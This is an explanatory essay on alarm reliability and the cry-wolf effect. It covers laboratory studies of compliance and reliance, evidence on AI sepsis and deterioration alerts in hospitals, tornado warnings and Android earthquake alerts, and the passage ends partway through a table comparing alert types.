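Under Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance on silence, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance on silence. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that moving an alert threshold should therefore change compliance and reliance in opposite directions. If a hospital lowered its threshold, staff would get more false alarms and comply less, but they could worry less while the system was silent.

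Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction with 32 students. Each used a joystick to track a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

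Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge more closely and did worse at tracking. When the aid did alert them, they responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds).

False alarms harmed both how students responded to alerts and how they performed when the aid was silent. After a true alert, students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, while students with no aid took 0.91 seconds to notice the same failures. When their aid was silent, they also tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid. This caution was unnecessary because their aid never missed a failure. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

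The groups had only eight students each, and the two faulty aids were extreme cases that each made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, therefore tested aids that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". In two of the groups, 90% of green cues were correct, but red cues were correct 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Only the students with the more accurate red cues made use of the green cues, even though the green cues were equally accurate in both groups.

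The researchers did not find the reverse effect. When they held the red cues at 90% and made the green ones better or worse, they saw no change in compliance, though with about 15 students in each group, they could easily have missed a small one.

In Rice (2009), people searched aerial photographs for weapons with the help of an aid that made either false alarms or misses. False alarms reduced compliance with the aid's alerts a lot and reliance on its silence a little, while misses mainly reduced reliance and had a small effect on compliance. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, concluded from a similar experiment that a single kind of trust can't explain how people respond to such aids.

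Manzey and colleagues' results seem to support Meyer. When students couldn't check, they let nearly all green lights pass at NPVs of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.86, although the share of alarms that were false fell from 90% to 50%. But because the researchers varied only how common faults were, the students with the most false alarms also had the most dependable green lights. The higher NPV could have hidden any damage that false alarms did to reliance. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the experiments to settle this.

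On balance, responding to alerts (compliance) and assuming all is well when there are none (reliance) are separate behaviours, but they are probably not independent. False alarms appear to weaken both, while misses mainly weaken reliance. A hospital that lowers its alert threshold therefore can't count on staff worrying less between alerts.

### Why false alarms might do more damage

False alarms are easier to notice than misses, because someone who responds to a false alarm usually discovers the mistake at once, while a missed event may go unnoticed for a long time or forever. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people who keep noticing false alarms may come to see the system as generally bad, without separating its two kinds of error. The difference in visibility can't be the whole explanation, though. Wiczorek and colleagues showed a cue in every trial and told students afterwards whether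 their decision was right, and poor red cues still reduced the use of green ones even though misses were as visible as false alarms.

The interruptions themselves may also worsen a person's tracking, whatever that person thinks of the aid. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the aid prone to false alarms gave 72 alerts in 80 trials, compared with 40 from the perfect aid and eight from the one prone to misses. But again, this explanation doesn't fit the experiment with blurred digits, in which every group saw a cue before every image.

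Dixon and colleagues doubted that people look at the gauge during silence to prepare for the next alert. People who had prepared should have responded faster, but these students responded more slowly.

Fear of missing an event may be a better explanation. If people fear a missed event more than a needless response, any doubt about the system, whether from misses or false alarms, will make them reluctant to do nothing. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* by changing how dangerous a task seemed. They told half of 72 students that the task was screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that it was sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Both groups actually searched for a 3 among blurred digits. Students gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost two for taking a second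 look at the image.

Some students used a system prone to false alarms, in which 60% of alarms (PPV 0.6) and 80% of all-clears (NPV 0.8) were correct. Students who believed they were screening for cancer often took a second look after both alarms and all-clears, while those who believed they were sorting tissue did so far less often. False alarms therefore made people doubt the all-clears mainly when a miss sounded dangerous.

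Another group had a system whose two cues were equally reliable, at 0.8 each. These students still took a second look more often when the cue was "no target", which also fits a fear of missing something. But the students sorting tissue did the same, even though nothing in their instructions made one type of tissue more important. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the sorting still felt like a detection task because the students were searching for a 3.

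Manzey and colleagues' students were also quick to lose trust in green lights. When they had only the arithmetic to do and could run an eight-second check, they checked practically no green lights at an NPV of 0.98, but about 40% at 0.93. When the coolant task also kept them busy, they checked only about 9% at 0.93. People seem to rely on green lights more when they are busy, perhaps because they have little choice.

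### When people can see what set off the alarm

Two systems with the same share of false alarms can affect people very differently. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) studied 64 drivers in a simulator with different collision warning systems. One group received only accurate warnings, and another received none. In the other two groups, only five of the 17 warnings (29%) came before a real danger.

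Those two groups differed in whether drivers could see a reason for the other 12 warnings. One group received *unnecessary alarms*, which went off for something visible but harmless, such as a car ahead slowing to turn right. The other received alarms at seemingly random moments, with nothing on the road to explain them.

Drivers with unnecessary alarms rated their trust in the system at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for drivers whose system was always accurate and 2.5 for drivers with random alarms. In four dangerous situations that developed gradually, drivers with unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers with random alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers who had no warning system.

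Drivers who received understandable alarms also braked more often than the others in harmless situations. Distracted drivers with random alarms still lifted their foot off the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers with no warnings. The researchers found no difference between the groups in one sudden emergency at the end of the drive. Still, the positive predictive value (PPV) was identical in the two groups with imperfect systems, so it can't explain why one complied more than the other.

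Air traffic controllers have a system that alerts them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 of these alerts received at work. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals for the five centres, 497 alerts and 47% false.

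Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true ones or responded to them later, as would be expected from a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but nothing indicated that the ignored alerts were true, so the controllers seem to have been ignoring false ones.

The controllers could do this because they didn't depend on the alert to know what was happening. They follow the aircraft on radar, and they had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. But when two flight paths were harder to picture, even these experts relied on the alerting system more and complied with its alerts less.

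This was an observational study, and the centres may have differed in ways other than their false alerts. More than half of the alerts were true, compared with 14.5% of sepsis alerts at the Tufts hospitals, so the results don't show that controllers would stay as attentive if six out of seven alerts were false.

A nurse with an unexplained sepsis alert is in a weaker position than the controllers. The nurse can examine the patient, but someone who will develop sepsis in six hours may look well now. Checking is slow and often inconclusive, whereas in Manzey and colleagues' experiments checking always gave the right answer. If the screen shows only a number and a red bar, a false alert may seem as random to the nurse as the unexplained alarms did to the drivers, even if the model was responding to something real, such as a fast heart rate.

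The laboratory results may not apply exactly to AI systems. The researchers scripted the errors of their simulated aids, often at random, while a trained model tends to make more mistakes with some kinds of patients than others. Experienced nurses might therefore learn which alerts to doubt, which the students in the chemical plant study could not do.

Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm when nobody can check the alarms and missing a real event would be dangerous. Left to their own judgment, some people will ignore nearly every alarm and others will respond to a more or less random selection. Airlines already have this rule for the cockpit system that warns pilots of a possible collision. In a hospital, such a rule would be practical only if the required response were quick and did little harm when the alert was false.

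## AI alerts in hospitals and their effect on care

An alert helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it, and changes the treatment in time. Hospital software records who opened an alert and what they entered, but whether patients do better as a result is much harder to measure, partly because clinicians choose which alerts to act on.

### Who opens the alerts

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) examines its use at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. When the model flagged a patient, an icon appeared in the clinician's patient list. It did not interrupt other work, and nobody had to respond. A doctor or other prescriber who clicked the icon saw the factors that set off the alert, the estimated risk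 of sepsis and death, and the sepsis treatments the patient had received. The clinician could then enter whether the patient had sepsis.

TREWS, a sepsis alert system, flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, and about a quarter of the flagged visits involved sepsis. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the flagged visits, 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45% for earlier systems. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023.

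Henry and colleagues suggest several reasons for the high rate, including fewer false alerts, the icon's place in software that clinicians already had open, and the reasons shown on the screen. TREWS combined these features, so the study can't separate their effects. Experience also seems to have helped, as clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were 22% more likely than others to evaluate the next one on time. They were less likely to do so when their unit had received many alerts in the past 24 hours, which could be due to a cry-wolf effect or just a busy day.

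An entry in the software doesn't prove that anyone went to the bedside. Some clinicians may have examined and treated a patient because of the icon without recording it.

### Why clinicians can be right to override most alerts

A hospital's override rate doesn't show whether its clinicians are overriding the right alerts. If most alerts are false, a good clinician will override most of them. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 145 are true, as at the Tufts hospitals. In the first, clinicians examine every patient and override only the 855 false alerts. In the second, they are too busy to look and ignore 855 alerts at random, including about 124 true ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 85.5%.

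To tell these hospitals apart, researchers have to find out which patients had sepsis. Henry and colleagues did this afterwards from health records, and their figures give a rough breakdown of the 28,243 alerts that clinicians evaluated.

| Clinician's entry | Records later showed sepsis | Records did not show sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (confirmed the alert) | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
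| No sepsis (dismissed the alert) | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |

Clinicians dismissed 62% of the alerts they evaluated, and about seven in eight of those dismissals were for patients whose records never showed sepsis. They confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and about 25% of the alerts for other patients, so they could often tell true alerts from false ones.

The confirmations look worse than the dismissals, because almost half were for patients whose records did not show sepsis. Some of these patients may have received unnecessary antibiotics, but Henry and colleagues say they had no good way to measure this. But the definition of sepsis required organ damage, which early treatment may have prevented in some patients who did have a dangerous infection. A dismissal may also have been right when the clinician entered it, even if the patient developed sepsis later.

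Some of the dismissals were mistakes. Clinicians dismissed the alerts for 712 (29%) of the 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alert got a response within three hours and who later needed a substantial course of antibiotics. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger, lacked the key symptoms of sepsis, or was severely ill in general.

An early warning could be most useful for patients without symptoms, although it is reasonable to doubt alerts about them. If clinicians confirm only the alerts that match what they can already see, they will learn little from the system.

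Wrong dismissals were also more common in the evening and overnight, even after the researchers accounted for differences between patients. The researchers suspect that heavier workloads made dismissing an alert seem quicker than completing the evaluation. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study also checked fewer alarms when they had a second task.

### Whether an alert changes treatment

Clinicians often say that an alert made no difference. In one survey, 180 nurses and 107 providers (doctors and other prescribers) rated 362 alerts from a machine-learning sepsis system, and few said that an alert had changed the patient's care. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract from the same project, gives interim results for 247 alerts, based on answers that 132 nurses and 83 providers gave within six hours of the alert.

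| Answer within six hours | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Found something new about the patient after the alert | 20% | 10% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's sepsis risk | 58% | 64% |
| Alert changed how they managed the patient | 28% | 6% |
| Found the alert helpful | 40% | 13% |

The model had looked excellent in testing, where an alert multiplied the odds of severe sepsis by 13. But an alert can be correct without giving clinicians anything to do. Those who found the alerts unhelpful complained that they went off for irrelevant findings or for problems the staff already knew about.

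Nurses benefited more from the alerts than providers did. Those who found the alerts helpful mentioned better team communication and closer patient monitoring. Providers who write prescriptions may not consider either of these a change in management.

Even 6% isn't necessarily a failure, for the same reason that an alert can deserve a response although it is usually false. The ratings also reflect only the impressions of clinicians who chose to answer, and clinicians may not notice when an alert makes them watch a patient more closely.

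Order times provide more objective evidence. Henry and colleagues found that patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when nobody did. This difference shows that clinicians acted on their beliefs, but not that the alert changed those beliefs. A clinician who confirms an alert believes the patient has sepsis, and would order antibiotics sooner than one who has decided that the patient doesn't.

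### Why patients do better when someone acts on their alert

In 2022, the TREWS team published a study of these patients' outcomes. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research by Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), reports the study's main result. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative difference of 18.7% after adjustment for differences between patients. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* presented this as an effect of the software.

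The study can't show that, because every patient in it had an alert and the two groups differed in how clinicians responded, which isn't random. In a hypothetical case where responding to an alert has no effect, 1,000 patients have an alert. Half have an obvious infection and a 5% risk of death, and the other half have a confusing mix of illnesses and a 15% risk. Clinicians act on 80% of the alerts for the obvious cases and 20% for the confusing ones.

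| | Obvious infection | Confusing illness | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acted on the alert | 400 | 100 | 35 | 7% |
| Clinician did not act | 100 | 400 | 65 | 13% |

In this example, acting on the alert appears to cut deaths almost in half, although it saved nobody. The example resembles what happened with TREWS, where clinicians more often dismissed alerts for severely ill patients and for patients without typical symptoms. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences of this kind, but doctors at the bedside notice things that are never recorded. Azamfirei and colleagues also conclude that the study can't show that the alert caused the difference in deaths.

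A recent Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It followed 35,627 admissions to the general wards of one hospital during 2023. The software, DeepCARS, calculated a score from 0 to 100 from four vital signs and issued an alert at 95. Of the 2,906 admissions with an alert, staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 (48.4%), and the researchers compared these with the rest.

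Cardiac arrest on the ward occurred in 1.06% of the patients whose alerts staff acted on (about 15 arrests) and 2.07% of the others (about 31). In-hospital death rates were 1.70% (about 24 deaths) and 2.74% (about 41). With counts this small, a few more or fewer cases would noticeably change the comparison.

Two features of the design could have produced a gap like this even if the software had no benefit. A patient whose heart stopped before staff responded to the alert would presumably count as one whose alert staff had not acted on, so the other group would include only patients who had no arrest before the response. The main outcome also included only arrests on general wards. Staff can respond to an alert by moving the patient to intensive care, where an arrest would not be counted.

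Staffing may have mattered too. The hospital's rapid response team, which reviewed the alerts, worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on non-holiday weekdays, less than a third of the week. If staff acted on fewer alerts at night and on weekends, the comparison would partly reflect how well staffed the hospital was when patients deteriorated. Park and colleagues adjusted for the day of admission, but a patient admitted on a Tuesday can deteriorate on a Saturday night.

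However, patients whose alerts staff acted on had worse scores when the alert went off, which should have made their outcomes worse. The researchers also got similar results when they matched patients on age, department and other recorded characteristics, though matching can't correct for unrecorded differences. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes the software. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, describes a plan for a stronger test, a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of patients or wards begin using a system at different times, in random order.

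### Studies with fairer comparisons

Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing patients whose clinicians could see the alerts with patients whose clinicians could not, regardless of how the clinicians responded. The largest such trial tested CONCERN, a system that uses the way nurses keep records to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating. Nurses who are worried about a patient may check vital signs every two hours instead of the required six, or withhold a heart drug because the pulse is unusually slow. They often do this before the vital signs look alarming, but doctors may not notice the pattern in the records.

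*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems either to display the CONCERN score or to continue as usual. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. Nurses and prescribers in the units with the score saw a green, yellow or red icon next to each patient's name, updated every hour. The hospitals didn't change their rules for dealing with deteriorating patients. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

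| | CONCERN displayed | Usual care | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | Shorter |

More transfers and fewer deaths are consistent with staff recognising deterioration sooner and moving patients while treatment could still help. Rossetti and colleagues found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or 30-day readmissions.

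NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. These raw rates probably overstate the benefit slightly. By chance, 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the CONCERN units, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The 35.6% figure adjusts for this. Applying it to the usual-care death rate gives about one death fewer for every 300 patients, which would still be a very large benefit from displaying a coloured icon.

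The fall in deaths may partly reflect how the researchers counted them. They counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the stay, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and then died counted as a transfer. CONCERN increased transfers, which could have moved some deaths out of the count. On the adjusted figures, there were about 100 more transfers than expected and about 100 fewer deaths, so this could explain the whole result only if nearly every extra patient transferred had died, which is very unlikely. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, which probably made the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller.

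Researchers have also tested systems other than CONCERN in randomized trials. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians received warnings about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death, and the trial met its main goal. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) also ran a randomized trial, reported in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. A trial in Thailand assigned groups of emergency patients to a machine-learning sepsis alert or to usual care. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other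 group. Only three of the 11 studies in that review looked at what happened after a hospital started using the alerts, while the rest tested only the models.

When a trial isn't possible, researchers can estimate an alert's effect by comparing patients who score just above its threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are much alike, but only the first gets an alert, so if their outcomes differ sharply, the alert and the response to it are the likely cause. Robert Gallo and colleagues at Stanford used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study Epic's general deterioration score in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). Inside Precision Medicine's *AI Tool Can Predict Hospitalized Patients at Risk of Deterioration* reports that the intervention lowered the risk of emergency outcomes by 10.4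 percentage points. The method estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, and the effect could be different for those with much higher scores.

Comparisons of a hospital before and after it turns on an alert provide weaker evidence. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared 86,884 hospital visits from the 14 months before one health system showed clinicians the scores from Epic's sepsis model with 14,254 visits from the four months afterwards. Based on the earlier visits, the researchers predicted a death rate of 1.82% and antibiotic use of 47.0% without the model. The actual figures were 1.21% and 43.5%. The lower antibiotic use is welcome because sepsis alerts could lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics than they need to.

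The fall in deaths seems too large for the alert to explain. If 5% of inpatients had sepsis and 15% of those died, 0.75% of all inpatients would die of it. The alert would have had to prevent about four out of five of those deaths to lower the overall death rate by 0.61 percentage points. Sepsis also became less common once the alerts began, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed. The four months ran from late August to late December and missed most of the winter, when hospitals usually see more serious infections.

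### Who should receive the alert

TREWS flagged patients directly to the doctors and prescribers treating them, and CONCERN showed its icon to everyone on the patient's team. Other hospitals send alerts first to a nurse, who checks them and passes on those that seem to matter.

Duke University Hospital sent its Sepsis Watch alerts to the nurses of its rapid response team because an earlier alert had fatigued frontline staff, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* studied the COMPOSER sepsis alert in emergency departments, where alerts went to the patient's own nurse. Nurses passed about 55% of them on to a physician. Nurses open their patients' charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and miss an alert that appears only in an open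 chart. Patients whose nurses passed on the alert were more likely to get antibiotics in time, but this comparison groups patients by how clinicians responded, so passing on the alert may not explain the difference.

Screening can greatly increase the share of true alerts among those that doctors see. Suppose nurses screened 1,000 alerts from the Tufts hospitals and judged them as well as clinicians judged the TREWS alerts, passing on 71% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones. Doctors would receive about 320 alerts, and about 32% would be true instead of 14.5%. The nurses would also stop about 42 of the 145 true alerts. Screening probably still helps if doctors would otherwise have ignored most of the 1,000 alerts.

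A dedicated nurse has time to check alerts and sees enough of them to learn which kinds are usually false, but the bedside nurse knows the patient better and is already nearby. Dedicated staff are also expensive, and Henry and colleagues argue that hospitals can't keep adding reviewers as they monitor more conditions. If the team works only on weekdays, as in the Korean hospital, the ward staff have to handle alerts without it for most of the week.

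Evidence on central review is encouraging but hard to interpret. Park and colleagues describe a large 2020 study by Escobar and others in which nurses reviewed alerts remotely, instead of the software showing them to ward staff, and deaths fell. Park and colleagues point out that the hospitals had also reorganised their response teams and added staff, which could have helped patients even without AI. None of these studies randomly assigned the same alerts to bedside clinicians in some units and a dedicated team in others, so the choice between the two still depends mostly on a hospital's staffing and its share of false alerts.

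### Whether the alerts needed reasons

CONCERN, which has the strongest evidence of benefit, did show reasons for its scores, but the first screen had only a coloured icon. According to the trial's supplementary material (Rossetti, 2025, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*), a double-click showed the factors behind the score, its trend over up to 72 hours, and how the patient compared with others in the hospital. Clicking on a factor opened the underlying data. TREWS also listed its reasons one click away. The DeepCARS display described by Park and colleagues shows a number next to the vital signs, which are also the model's only inputs. Staff could see that a patient's pulse was fast, but not how much it had raised the score.

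The CONCERN trial compared the whole system, including its reasons and staff training, with no system. It shows that an alert with reasons available can help patients, but not that the reasons were necessary. A trial could test whether they were by giving every unit the icon but only half of them the screen that gives the reasons. In the Korean study, the alerts came without a list of reasons, and staff acted on about half of them. Nobody knows whether a list would have made staff act on more of the true alerts.

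Reasons probably matter most when they tell the person receiving the alert something new. For example, a doctor who learns that the nurse has been checking a patient every two hours can go and ask why. But a doctor learns nothing new from reading that a patient with known pneumonia has a fever, and the clinicians who complained about alerts for known problems would have complained even if the alerts had been fully explained.

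## Public warnings for storms and earthquakes

A weather service that warns a county about a tornado has far less control over what happens next than a hospital, which can train its staff to use an alert and send someone to check the patient. The people who get the tornado warning are mostly untrained, may hear only a few warnings a year, and rarely learn how forecasters reached their decision.

Acting on the warning can also be risky. The standard US advice is to shelter where you are as soon as a tornado warning arrives, but people in cars or mobile homes are told to find other shelter (Trainor et al., 2015). For a family in a mobile home, that can mean driving through a storm at night because of a warning that is probably false.

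### What counts as a false alarm

Meteorologists usually report the *false alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that no event follows. It equals 100% minus the positive predictive value (PPV). The *false alarm rate* is a different measure, the share of non-events that trigger a warning, and equals 100% minus the specificity. For the sepsis model at the Tufts hospitals, the false alarm ratio was 85.5% and the false alarm rate was 12.4%.

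The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate differ much more for tornadoes. Suppose a county gets 10 warnings on 10 different days over ten years, and a tornado follows three of them. The false alarm ratio is 70%, roughly the US national figure in recent decades. The false alarm rate is seven out of about 3,650 days without a tornado, or 0.2%. Counting hours instead of days lowers the rate to less than 0.01%. Because the rate depends on this arbitrary choice of unit, the ratio is more useful. It is also closer to what residents experience.

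Residents may still count false alarms differently from the weather service. A warning covers an area much larger than a tornado's path, so most people inside it never see the tornado, even when the forecasters are right. Trainor and colleagues found that people's definitions of a false alarm vary widely. Someone whose street was untouched may remember a warning as a false alarm even though it was officially recorded as a success.

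### Whether false tornado warnings cost lives

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory comes from deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 in areas of the United States with higher and lower false alarm ratios, holding other recorded influences constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, depending on how they defined the area and the period.

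Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and *lead time*, the minutes between a warning and the tornado, had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the National Weather Service, which issues US tornado warnings, could not expect to save lives by raising or lowering its warning threshold, and would need better forecasts to do so.

Simmons and Sutter had data on false warnings and casualties, but not on how people responded to the warnings. False alarm ratios might be higher where tornadoes are harder to see coming, or where something else the records don't capture makes them deadlier.

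Trainor and colleagues filled part of the gap with a survey. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But a county's actual ratio did not predict what people thought the ratio was. This is odd, because the usual explanation of the cry-wolf effect is that people notice false alarms and stop believing warnings.

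One reason may be that people see too few warnings to judge how many are false. If 70% of warnings are false and you have lived through five, there is a 17% chance that all five were false and a 16% chance that at most two were. Neighbours in the same county could therefore form very different impressions, and people would find it almost impossible to tell from experience whether their county's ratio was 65% or 75%. The actual ratio could still affect behaviour without changing people's estimates of it, for example if local habits of ignoring the siren build up over decades. Something else about those counties could also explain the behaviour.

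*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less. Those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical warning. The researchers matched the answers to official archives and found that people's impressions of the system's errors partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes where they lived, along with their knowledge and background. This finding conflicts with Trainor's result on perceptions. The survey measured only what people said they would do.

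Later work in the southeastern United States weakened the case for a cry-wolf effect. Across four surveys of 4,162 people, residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates again did not correlate with the actual false alarm ratios in their counties. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. People who thought more warnings were false were slightly more inclined to take shelter, which nobody has explained well. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely are both more aware of false alarms and more careful.

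The survey results conflict, and the casualty data, which measure the outcome that matters most, can't show the mechanism. A moderate cry-wolf effect seems more likely than none. But there is no sign of the collapse in responses that Manzey and colleagues saw among students who couldn't check their alarms. Ignoring a tornado warning can be fatal, and people can often check one by looking at the sky, a radar map or the television.

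### False alarms and probabilities on icy roads

Unlike a survey, an experiment can vary the number of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a much larger penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid, which sometimes gave false alarms by recommending salt on nights that stayed above freezing. The number of false alarms varied between groups, and some participants also saw the probability of freezing.

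In a study of weather decisions, 354 participants trusted advice less and followed it less often when it produced many more false alarms. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) announced the study. In InsuranceNewsNet's longer version, which has the same title, the researchers call the result the first controlled evidence of a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions and describe the effect as moderate. Slightly lowering the number of false alarms made no significant difference to compliance or decision quality.

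Decisions also got worse when false alarms were very rare. This fits the cost-benefit rule for alerts. If salting costs 1 unit and an untreated icy road costs 6, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, so good advice will often be a false alarm. An aid that advises salting only when freezing is at least 50% likely will give fewer false alarms, but roads will go unsalted on many nights when salting would have been worthwhile.

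Showing participants the probability helped more than reducing false alarms. Those who saw it followed the advice more often and made better decisions. If the road is merely wet the next morning, advice to salt it looks like a mistake, but a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing gives people no reason to think it was wrong. Similarly, in a later laboratory game, the cry-wolf effect made recommendations to take precautions less effective when they came without probabilities. Forecasts that combined recommendations with probabilities had most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the probabilities led to the recommendation was not a good substitute for showing them.

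Participants had many nights to learn how the aid behaved, and they risked points or small sums, not their homes. US tornado warnings are still yes-or-no, although forecasters can add stronger wording, such as "tornado emergency", when they are more certain.

### Earthquake alerts on phones

Human forecasters decide whether to issue tornado warnings, but earthquake alerts have to go out within seconds, so software issues them without human review. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such system, Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which sends about 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries.

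The system uses the sensor that rotates a phone's screen when you turn it sideways. Earthquakes send out a fast, weak wave (the P-wave) followed by a slower, more damaging one (the S-wave). When a phone that is plugged in and lying still detects a sudden shake, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server. Because a single phone may shake for other reasons, such as someone bumping the table, the server checks whether signals from many phones fit an earthquake spreading out from a single point, then estimates its location and magnitude. If the estimated magnitude is above 4.5, the server sends alerts to phones in areas where people are likely to feel shaking. The alerts travel over the internet far faster than the S-wave travels through the ground.

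By the end of March 2024, the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events, three of which were not earthquakes. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and the third came from a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once. This false alarm ratio is far lower than that of tornado warnings.

Detecting an earthquake is easier than judging how large it will become, partly because the earthquake has already begun when the alert goes out. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024) explain in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* that a warning for a very large earthquake has to go out before the earthquake reaches its full size. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye in February 2023, Google's system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, according to Android Authority. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9.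 Over 55,000 people died in the disaster, and people who relied on their phones for a warning would have underestimated the danger.

*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) examines a later and more successful case, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, in April 2025. The system detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users, but its two kinds of alert performed very differently.

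| | Be Aware | Take Action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shaking | Weak | Moderate or stronger |
| What the phone does | Shows an ordinary notification with a special sound | Fills the screen and makes a loud noise |
| If the phone is on Do Not Disturb | Stays silent | Sounds anyway |
| Share of people in the shaken area it could reach in time | 90% | Almost none |

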